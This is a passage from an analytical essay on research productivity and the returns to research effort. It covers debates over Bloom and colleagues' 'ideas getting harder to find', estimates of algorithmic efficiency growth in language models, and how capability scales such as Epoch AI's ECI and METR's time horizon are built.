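The estimate of r also depends on the unit used to measure progress. The number of transistors per square millimetre rises with the inverse square of their width. Using width instead of density would therefore halve the measured growth rate and give an r of about 2.5 for the same research.

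### What counts as one idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the definition of an idea determines the result. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same transistor counts would imply that research productivity increased about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors added each year grew more than a million-fold while the number of researchers grew only 18-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark.

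Bloom and colleagues admit that their definition is a convenience and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The Jones equation can express both the absolute and the percentage calculation. When β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips (0.2), absolute gains per researcher grow while percentage gains shrink.

For the US economy, research productivity also fell when measured as the absolute gain in total factor productivity (TFP) per researcher instead of the percentage gain. TFP growth of 1.5 per cent a year raises its level about 3.3-fold in 80 years. The percentage gain per researcher fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain fell about 12-fold. The same calculation for corn seeds gives a fall of about 30-fold in the absolute gain per researcher.

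Guzey and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the definition changes between fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Crop yields have also risen in roughly a straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues measure their growth in percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that a researcher who picks whichever measure has been growing steadily will always find a steady flow of ideas, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. They calculate that medical research productivity between 1975 and 2006 fell by a factor of 1.9 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if life expectancy is the logarithm of the number of ideas. They prefer the logarithm because the risk of dying climbs steeply with age, so each extra year of life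 expectancy should take more ideas than the last.

Bloom and colleagues defend the published article by arguing that a better output measure would have to differ enormously from theirs to show constant research productivity. Research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years in their series, so the true growth rate of output would have to double that often too. This is a good reply to someone who thinks official statistics miss a percentage point of growth each year, but it does not answer Guzey and colleagues, who propose a different definition of an idea rather than a correction to the data.

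A forecaster can mostly avoid the argument over what "harder" means, because r describes the same history under either definition. For crops, though, r can depend on the period studied. If yields rise in a straight line while research grows exponentially, the percentage growth in yields keeps falling, and so does its ratio to the growth rate of research. A study of a later period would then find a lower r, even if nothing about plant breeding had changed.

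### Better researchers, worse researchers and no researchers

Deflating by wages corrects for falling talent only if less able researchers earn less, and a laboratory may pay everyone of the same rank the same salary. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2023 that the correction may be too small because, in Erdil and colleagues' summary, the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If the correction is too small, the deflated figures overstate the growth of effort, and r is higher. For example, if average ability in the United States had fallen by 1 per cent a year, effort would have grown at 3.3 per cent and the simple division would give 0.45 instead of 0.35.

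Bloom and colleagues recognise that as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduate incomes would understate the rise in the cost of hiring a researcher of constant ability. They repeated their calculations with GDP per person as the deflator and got similar results. That check helps with changes in the average graduate, but not with the possibility that weaker candidates have been entering research.

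TFP is also a doubtful measure of ideas. It is a residual, so it changes when economists revise how they measure education, capital or misallocated resources. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) cites an estimate that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from customers moving to companies with high profit margins. If that share applied to the whole period, ideas would have grown half as fast and r would be about 0.15.

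The most basic doubt is whether the US series contain any information about the effect of research, since Erdil and colleagues found no significant effect of effort in them. One could also divide TFP growth by the growth of air travel, but the result wouldn't show that air travel affects TFP. Economists have good reasons to think that research matters more, but those reasons come from outside the two series.

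Even if research drives growth, the decline in its productivity may have causes other than a shortage of ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position without improving their products, and that cuts in basic research may have made everyone else's research less productive. β would then partly measure company strategy and government budgets.

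### Patents tell a different story

Some economists count patents instead of measuring productivity, and they get more optimistic results. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth, which Bloom and colleagues combine. They find that US companies get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that an extra 1 per cent of research raises patenting by at least as much as before. Companies whose patents grow faster also still raise their labour productivity faster, and the difference has stayed fairly steady. But the average growth of companies, after allowing for growth in their patents, has declined. On this account, research has kept its value over four decades and something else has slowed the economy.

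Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* takes a similar view, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, applies the finding to AI. A large supply of AI researchers is the obvious remedy for slow growth if Bloom and colleagues are right, but if Fort and colleagues are right, those researchers might produce many more inventions without much effect on the economy.

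The weak point of this evidence is its use of patents to measure ideas. Companies may patent more because the law has changed or to block competitors. If the average patent now represents a smaller idea than it did in 1980, patents per researcher can rise while ideas per researcher fall.

Growiec and colleagues also use patents, and their data show how much the choice of output measure matters. Between 1968 and 2019, US patents in force grew at 2.4 per cent a year and the number of researchers at 2.1 per cent. If we treat patents in force as the stock of ideas, dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 1.15. The same calculation with TFP as the output gave 0.35 for the US. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from the measure of output.

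### Researchers need equipment

Growiec and colleagues think the usual equation leaves out the equipment researchers use, such as laboratories, telescopes and computers. This equipment accumulates over many years, so one year's spending is a poor measure of it. They estimated the stock of US research equipment for each year by adding that year's investment to what remained of the old stock, assuming that 15 per cent wears out or becomes obsolete annually.

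They then estimated the elasticity of substitution between equipment and researchers at 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.75, if researchers become 10 per cent more expensive relative to equipment, laboratories raise the ratio of equipment to researchers by only about 7.5 per cent. Any value below 1 makes the two inputs complements, so that a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other. The standard formula, here with equal weights, is

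$$I = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}R^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where K is equipment, R is researchers and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose K and R both start at 1 and σ is 0.75. Doubling the researchers without buying equipment raises effort by 39 per cent, and ten times as many researchers raise it about 2.5-fold. Even an unlimited number could not raise it more than eightfold. That ceiling is very sensitive to σ: it is 5 if σ is 0.7 and 16 if σ is 0.8, so the range that Growiec and colleagues report leaves a good deal open.

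After allowing for equipment, they find that research productivity has fluctuated around a constant level. They conclude that ideas require more sophisticated equipment but are not getting harder to find. The next idea costs funders more either way, but the distinction matters when they decide what to spend money on, because hiring more people would be the wrong response to a shortage of equipment.

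These results rest mainly on patents, which have the weakness described earlier. Growiec and colleagues report that two other output measures, quality-adjusted TFP and a count of breakthrough patents, largely confirm the results.

### Pooling the published estimates

Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira combined many published estimates in two meta-analyses. According to Erdil and colleagues, the 2018 analysis found weakly diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas, and the 2020 analysis found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input at a given time. In the Jones equation, these results suggest a small positive β and a λ well below 1.

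A small β is hard to reconcile with the US productivity series, which would imply a β of about 1.7 even if λ were only 0.4. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that studies in this literature measure different things. Some use patents and others use TFP, and some count dollars while others count people. The two meta-analyses also leave r undetermined. With λ at 0.4, r is 2 if β is 0.2 and 0.5 if β is 0.8, and either value of β could be described as weakly diminishing returns.

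### What carries over to AI

These methods can be used for AI, but they need adapting. Dividing spending by wages is a reasonable way to measure effort when a laboratory mainly pays people, but an AI laboratory also buys a lot of computing. Suppose its spending doubles in a year, with the budget split equally between salaries and computing. Salaries rise by 10 per cent and the price of computing falls by 30 per cent. Dividing by wages alone puts effort at 1.8 times the previous year's level. Deflating each half by its own price and weighting them equally puts it at 2.3 times. The wage method would therefore overstate r by nearly 40 per cent.

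The Intel series shows the risk of measuring AI research with a single laboratory's accounts. A company that started small will show enormous growth in research effort, much of it because its share of the field has grown. Its products also improve because of discoveries made elsewhere.

The values of r in other fields are a poor guide to its value in AI. If AI research resembled the US economy as Bloom and colleagues measure it, r would be about 0.3, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, whereas a resemblance to chip design would put r at about 5. These records don't show which comparison is right, and measuring output in a different unit can move r across the threshold even within a single field.

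Another problem is that most of these series cover technologies that were already mature, whereas research on large language models is young, and a short record can mislead. Someone studying ten years of cancer trial data in 1985 would have concluded that medical ideas were getting easier to find.

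## Records of AI models: how fast algorithms have improved

The usable record for AI models starts in about 2012, so it is much shorter than the records for chips or crops, but it is more detailed. Researchers often publish a model's size, the amount of data it trained on and its scores on standard tests, which makes it possible to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, has grown. Estimates of the yearly gain for language models range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold. Small datasets cause some of this disagreement, but researchers have also measured different things under the same name.

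### Two ways to measure efficiency

The more direct way is to fix a level of performance and track how much training computation models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, so A had doubled about every 16 months.

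The measured rate of improvement depends on the performance level chosen. An old design can reach an easy level with a little extra computation, so better algorithms seem to matter little. At a hard level, the old design may need an enormous amount of computation or fail altogether, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried several levels in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The computation needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, so A grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. The computation needed to match another model, Megatron-LM, halved every 14.9 months, so A grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

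Few models perform close to any given level, and comparing a single pair can give an absurd rate of improvement. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training computation. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that compounding this fivefold reduction monthly for a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

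The other way is to fit a statistical equation to all the models at once, predicting performance from each model's size, training data and date. Any improvement associated with the date, after accounting for size and data, counts as algorithmic progress. Like total factor productivity, this measure is a remainder, so it includes the effects of anything the equation leaves out.

### The reference estimate for 2012 to 2023

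The claim that algorithms triple in efficiency every year usually comes from Ho and colleagues. Their figure is now historical because the data end in 2023, before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The figure also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the post-training that turns the model into a useful product.

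Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The analysis needed each model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), amount of training data, publication date and score on one of three standard collections of text, and they had all of these for 231 models. They used at most three models from each paper, because several near-identical models from one team would have made the estimate look more certain than it was.

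The score is the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct continuation a low probability has a high loss. The fitted equation is

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y (Y-Y_0)} + \frac{b}{D^{\delta}}\,e^{-\delta_y (Y-Y_0)}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b differ between the three collections of text. The first term is the error that comes from the model being too small, and the second is the error from having too little data. Both errors shrink as time passes, so a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as a larger model or a larger dataset.

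Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so one can add the two rates of progress to get the growth rate of A. With the published estimates of the four exponents,

$$g_A = \frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha} + \frac{\delta_y}{\delta} = \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.96$$

At that rate, A doubles about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data and report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. In his 2026 essay, Ho gives a much wider interval, 1.5 to 64, after an update to the data.

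In this calculation, nearly all the progress comes from the data term, but that split is unreliable. Neither yearly rate differs significantly from zero. Higher estimates of one come with lower estimates of the other, and only their sum is reasonably stable.

The form of the equation is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score. Versions in which progress changes the exponents α and δ did nearly as well as the version they chose. If the exponents change, new methods would save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which the chosen version rules out.

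They also tested whether the rate of progress had changed, by letting it differ before and after a cut-off year. Progress was faster after every cut-off they tried, but the difference was large only for 2017, and the test could easily have missed smaller changes.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while the computation companies used for training grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the dataset. They attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms. But computation and algorithms improved together, so this estimate has the same collinearity problem as the US productivity data.

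Parker Whitfill also objected in 2025 that the equation assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to computation and underestimates the growth of A. If small models get published mainly when their methods are unusually good, the fit overestimates that growth. Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

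### Later estimates

Later estimates, mostly from newer models and broader tests, have tended to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures performance with a single score fitted to results on many tests, instead of the loss on a few collections of text. Its main estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with intervals for different families of models running from 2 to 50. A simpler regression gives 20 and comparing models directly gives 10, so the choice of method alone can change the estimate more than threefold.

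Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put the yearly factor of improvement at 3, with a range from 2 to 40. Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. He tried to cover all training, including post-training, but the post-training part is close to guesswork because companies publish so little about the computation they use for it.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on a line drawn through the models that reached each level with the least computation.

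| Source | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | Fitted equation |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× | Fitted equation |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× | Fitted equation |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× | Judgement |
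| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | not comparable | Fixed performance |

Other evidence favours the smaller figures in this table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Ho also estimated a yearly factor of 2 to 5 by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training computation but did far better on a test of general knowledge.

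Post-training probably explains part of the gap between the early and late estimates. Reasoning training, which came after the period that Ho and colleagues studied, greatly improved scores on mathematics and science tests. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests or trained them on text that contains the answers. Either would raise the scores, and therefore the measured A, without improving the models as much at other work.

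### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a capability that an earlier model had. Frontier progress is the gain that new methods bring to the most capable models. One measure of frontier progress is how much more computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model.

Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier would be equal if every new method saved the same proportion of computation at every scale. One reason they differ is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a language model called BERT and took 3 per cent of the computation to train. That counts as a 33-fold gain in catch-up progress. But it did not produce a model better than BERT, and it added 3 per cent to the computation already used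 to train BERT.

Catch-up progress is the right measure for predicting when a small company or a criminal group could train a model as capable as today's best, but it's a poor guide to how good the best models will be. MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 is explicitly for catch-up progress, so it does not directly contradict a much lower estimate for progress at the frontier.

The estimate is disputable even as a measure of catch-up. One objection in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is that some of the trend lines start with inefficient models such as Grok, which makes the later fall look steeper. The reply was that levels without the disputed models still show yearly factors of 16 to 26. This answers the objection about Grok but does not address models that developers tuned to the tests.

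### Swapping components in and out

A tenfold improvement each year compounds to a factor of a million in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, were released almost six years apart, and Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences between their designs could account for a factor of a million.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They started with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They then replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, a method called ablation, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

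Most components made little difference. A newer way to encode word positions saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) saved 1.17. Learning-rate schedules, which set how quickly the network changes during training, differed by less than 5 per cent. The largest savings came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range (1.87) and from a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters (1.67).

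The savings from different components also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, much less than the 3.55 implied by reverting each one separately. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern design than it did alongside others from its own time. Multiplying the results of separate ablations, a common way to estimate total progress, would therefore exaggerate it.

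### Gains that grow with scale

The second set of experiments compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, at a range of sizes. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove and fitted a curve to the rest. The remaining loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for modern Transformers, where C is training computation.

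The small difference between the exponents makes the Transformer's savings grow as performance improves. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of 77. A Transformer with four of its components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, so those later refinements barely affected how the savings grew.

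Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change that became more valuable with scale, a new rule for balancing model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that, as training compute $C$ increases, model size grow as $C^{0.73}$ and data only as $C^{0.27}$. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally. The new rule made little difference to small training runs, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it gave a 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023.

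The total reconstructed gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold for training runs of about $10^{22}$ operations, a typical size for notable models at the end of the period. The Transformer and the new rule for data account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a figure for a scale between these two, interpolated from an earlier version of the results.

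| Training computation (operations) | Gain in A, 2012–2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | about 20-fold | 1.3× |
| $10^{18}$ | 155-fold | 1.6× |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3,360-fold | 2.1× |

The middle figure is close to the rate in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

The bottom row is much less certain than the top one. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the curves must be extrapolated across several orders of magnitude in computation to reach the scale of 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured result at $10^{16}$ operations, gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, or yearly factors from 1.8 to 2.6. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers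 have spent far more time working out how to scale Transformers.

The finding that gains depend on scale is more robust than the estimate of total progress. The two scale-dependent changes still produced most of the progress under every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. They may have missed a third such change, because they treat mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant 2-fold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies that found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with computation.

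Gundlach acknowledges a selection effect in the other direction. He and his colleagues studied methods that are famous because they worked at large scale, and left out tricks that helped only small models and that everyone has since dropped.

### Why a single multiplier misleads

Suppose researchers discover one new method and then nothing else for three years, while the largest training run grows tenfold every year. With a budget of $10^{18}$ operations, the new method performs as well as the old one would with 8 times as many. Each tenfold increase in the budget doubles that advantage, which is close to what the fitted curves imply for the Transformer.

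| Year | Largest training run | Advantage at that scale | Advantage at $10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{18}$ | 8× | 8× |
| 1 | $10^{19}$ | 16× | 8× |
| 2 | $10^{20}$ | 32× | 8× |
| 3 | $10^{21}$ | 64× | 8× |

Someone who compares each year's largest model with the old method will report that A doubles annually, although nobody has invented anything since year 0. If the companies stopped buying more computing power, this progress would stop, even if every researcher kept working.

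The multiplier would also mislead a small laboratory. In year 3 the laboratory might read that algorithms are 64 times as efficient and expect its $10^{18}$ operations to do the work of $6.4 \times 10^{19}$, but they would do the work of only $8 \times 10^{18}$.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. If A is measured against the new method instead of the old one, it is 1 in every row and does not grow. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a realistic series of mixture-of-experts models of increasing size, whose efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers.

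This is a problem for the Jones equation, which treats A as the result of research effort. In the example, all the growth after year 0 comes from spending on computers, so crediting it to the researchers would overstate the returns to their research.

### Would the same methods have appeared without more computing power?

The slow rates at small scale may understate how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing. Researchers made these discoveries while budgets were growing fast, which probably affected what they looked for. A laboratory that expects ten times the computing power next year has good reason to prefer methods that work well in larger runs. With a fixed budget, the same researchers might have searched for savings at the scale they had, and found more of them than the record shows.

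Growing computing budgets also made some methods easier to find. Forethought imagines someone building the first Transformer with the computing power of 2026, and building it clumsily. A good Transformer might be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM and the clumsy one only 100 times, but a 100-fold gain would be hard to miss. At small scale, the same clumsy version might have lost to a well-tuned LSTM. On this argument, discoveries would have come more slowly if computing power had stayed scarce.

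A comment under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because shortages push researchers towards small hand-made improvements with no lasting value. If so, searching for savings at a fixed scale would have produced little.

Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the growing scale of actual training runs, and would have doubled more slowly, about every 13 months, with computation held at $10^{18}$ operations. The 13-month figure spreads a 155-fold gain over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, but Gundlach dates the same gain to 2012–2023, which gives a doubling time of about 18 months. Both the 13-month and 18-month figures assume that researchers would have made the same discoveries with a fixed budget. That assumption can't be tested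 against the record, because budgets grew throughout.

Forethought does not think the past rate is enough to predict the effect of a future freeze. If each scale of computing makes its own set of methods possible, a freeze at a much larger scale than today's might leave researchers with more or fewer methods to find than they had at $10^{18}$.

### Better data

The other hidden source of progress is training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects to calling all progress not explained by computation "algorithmic". Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the pages heavily, adjust the mix of subjects and add training text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks on which models are tested. Ho finds this persuasive and notes that leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on data.

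Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 model design and training settings to those of 2025 cut it by a factor of 3.7.

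If those savings were independent, making both changes would save a factor of 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years, so the two improvements overlap, and the share of each depends on which one is credited first. Taken at face value, the figures leave a factor of about 1.25 for the design if the data gets its full 12. If the design gets its full 3.7 instead, about 4 is left for the data, and the two shares are nearly equal.

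The experiment is also small, with at most $10^{19}$ operations per model. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They add that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which a comparison of small models cannot show.

Gundlach doubts that better text explains so much of the improvement. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model that matched the largest GPT-2 model on one test, using less than a third of the training text he believes OpenAI used. But OpenAI probably trained on a small dataset many times, while Karpathy used a larger one without repeating it. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, in a dataset of the same size, contributed a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. He finds it more plausible that data drives progress on specialized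 tests, such as those in advanced mathematics.

Millidge thinks the balance had begun to shift by 2025 as new algorithms contributed more, including better optimizers and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. He thinks data still played a part, because reinforcement learning became practical only once models were good enough to succeed at some of the tasks by themselves.

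If much of the progress comes from data, the definition of A still holds, since the same performance takes less training computation. But A no longer measures only what researchers have discovered. A company can also raise it by hiring mathematicians to write solved problems, or by running a large model for months to produce text for a smaller one. A count of researchers or of experimental compute may omit this spending, and omitting it makes the returns to research effort look too high.

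A also becomes more specific to the test. Training on many school-style questions can greatly reduce the computation a model needs to pass a school-style exam but do little for its ability to write software.

The data may also run short. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same collection of web pages, and each new filter has less left to remove. Unless text written by models can replace web pages, gains from better data will get harder to find, and a β fitted to the years when filtering was new would be too low.

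## Capability tests: what a point on a scale is worth

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute a company needs to reach a given level of performance, but not how much better one level is than another. Comparing levels requires a scale of capability, and researchers mostly use two. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, developed the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

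Both measures have risen quickly, but laboratories have also put far more effort into research. Whether returns are falling depends on how much progress a point or a minute represents.

### How Epoch AI fits the index

No single benchmark covers the whole range of models. Recent models all score close to 100 per cent on an easy one, and older models all score close to zero on a hard one. Epoch AI therefore links the benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams:

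$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model m, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark b and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20 to 80 per cent therefore takes a gain of about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

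Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It does not use release dates or training computation, so the method does not assume that abilities rise steadily over time. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The scores cannot determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI sets both by convention, requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to 1, then shifting and stretching the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

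### How METR fits the time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. About half of the human attempts at the longer tasks failed, so they don't count toward the averages. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

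Each AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) then tries every task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_a(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon and $\beta_a$ is the steepness of its curve, which has nothing to do with the β of the Jones equation. The formula is almost the same as Epoch AI's. The difference is that Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR takes a task's difficulty from a stopwatch.

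An agent with a one-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.86 should complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent success is only 12 minutes. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons are four to six times shorter at 80 per cent success than at 50 per cent.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

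### Order, intervals and ratios

A scale may support the claim that one model is better than another, that two gains are equally large, or that one model is twice as good as another. The Celsius scale supports only the first two kinds of claim. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, an ECI score means nothing in isolation, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the ECI's formula, equal gains multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. Ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Ratios of scores are meaningless, as they are for Celsius temperatures, because they depend on where the scale puts its zero. GPT-5's score is 1.15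 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale and about 1.46 times in the units of the original fit.

Even the equal intervals depend on the assumed curve. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale so that GPT-5 scored 170, bend every benchmark's curve to match, and still predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI chose the logistic curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape as computation grows. Those are sensible reasons, but they do not prove that a point at the top of the scale represents as much ability as a point at the bottom.

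Minutes have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but an agent with twice the horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability. Agents may also rank differently at different success rates, because their curves differ in steepness. An agent with a horizon of 80 minutes and a steepness of 0.5 is ahead of the one-hour agent above at 50 per cent success, but at 80 per cent success its horizon is 5 minutes and the one-hour agent's is 12.

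The two scales agree fairly well. In the original fit, a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Their agreement is some evidence that both reflect the same improvement, though any two measures that rise over the same years will correlate.

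### The unit decides the answer

Suppose the ECI of the best model rises by 15 points every year while research effort triples every year.

| Year | Research effort | ECI at the end of the year | Points gained per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 165 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 180 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 195 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 27 | 210 | 0.6 |

Calculating r requires the exponential of the score, as with any measure that rises in a straight line. Both exp(ECI) and effort grow at constant rates, so the ratio of those rates is constant too. Measured this way, research productivity does not collapse, even though points per unit of effort fall threefold each year.

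The size of that ratio depends on the exponential chosen. The table applies four measures of output to the same imaginary record. For effective compute, 6.5 ECI points correspond to an increase of one unit in its natural logarithm, an estimate discussed below.

| Measure of output | Yearly growth | Output growth ÷ effort growth |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score, starting from 150 | 1.10-fold, then 1.09-fold, then 1.08-fold | 0.09 and falling |
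| exp(ECI) | 3.3 million-fold | 13.7 |
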